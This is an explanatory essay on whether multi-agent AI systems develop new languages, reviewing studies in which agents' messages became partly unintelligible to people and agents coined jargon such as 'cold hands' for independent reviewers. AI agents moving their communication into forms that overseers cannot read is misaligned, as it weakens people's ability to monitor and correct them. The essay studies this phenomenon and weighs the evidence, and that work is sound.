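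There is good evidence, including from GlossoGen and Emergence World, that people cannot read some of the messages. In Emergence World, an experiment by the start-up Emergence, eight small populations of agents interacted for days or weeks. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people. But *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives examples that consist of ordinary English words. Agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", and "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against someone. These phrases are obscure to outsiders because they missed the conversations that gave the phrases their meaning.

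Text from language models can also be hard to read even when it has no private meanings. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions that are harder for people to process, including rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns. Conversely, a message that looks like nonsense may be easy to decode. For example, wpppwwwp is unreadable on its own, but anyone can interpret it using the instructions in the sender's prompt.

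The strongest evidence that messages inform the partner comes from the frozen-model game, where the receiver had nothing else that could identify the target. GlossoGen also provides support, because neither agent in the rescue could succeed alone. The evidence from Emergence World is weaker because, although phrases spread from agent to agent, agents can repeat a phrase without learning anything from it. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports less jargon when different models took part. That would fit with copies of the same model finding each other's phrases natural, but it doesn't show that any agent used the information in them.

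Correct answers also don't show that a message carries information. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, agents invent compact notations for reasoning and keep those that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them. But as on the standard benchmarks, a model may not need the notation to answer correctly.

Whether any of these systems is a new language depends partly on the definition. The frozen models' system is better described as a code. They matched letters to symbols in a new way, but they built the system from binary numbers and base-6 arithmetic they already knew, and it can describe only strings of three or four letters. The case for a new language is stronger in GlossoGen, where agents formed new expressions and newcomers learned them, although the agents started from English and could agree on conventions between rounds.

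Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages depart from English so far that people cannot understand them, but a language model may still be able to connect a string to the English words it came from. Consistently replacing each symbol with an arbitrary one would test this. If newcomers learned the altered version just as quickly, the language would not depend on its resemblance to English. If they learned it much more slowly, part of what looked like a new language would be abbreviated English that models can read more easily than people can.
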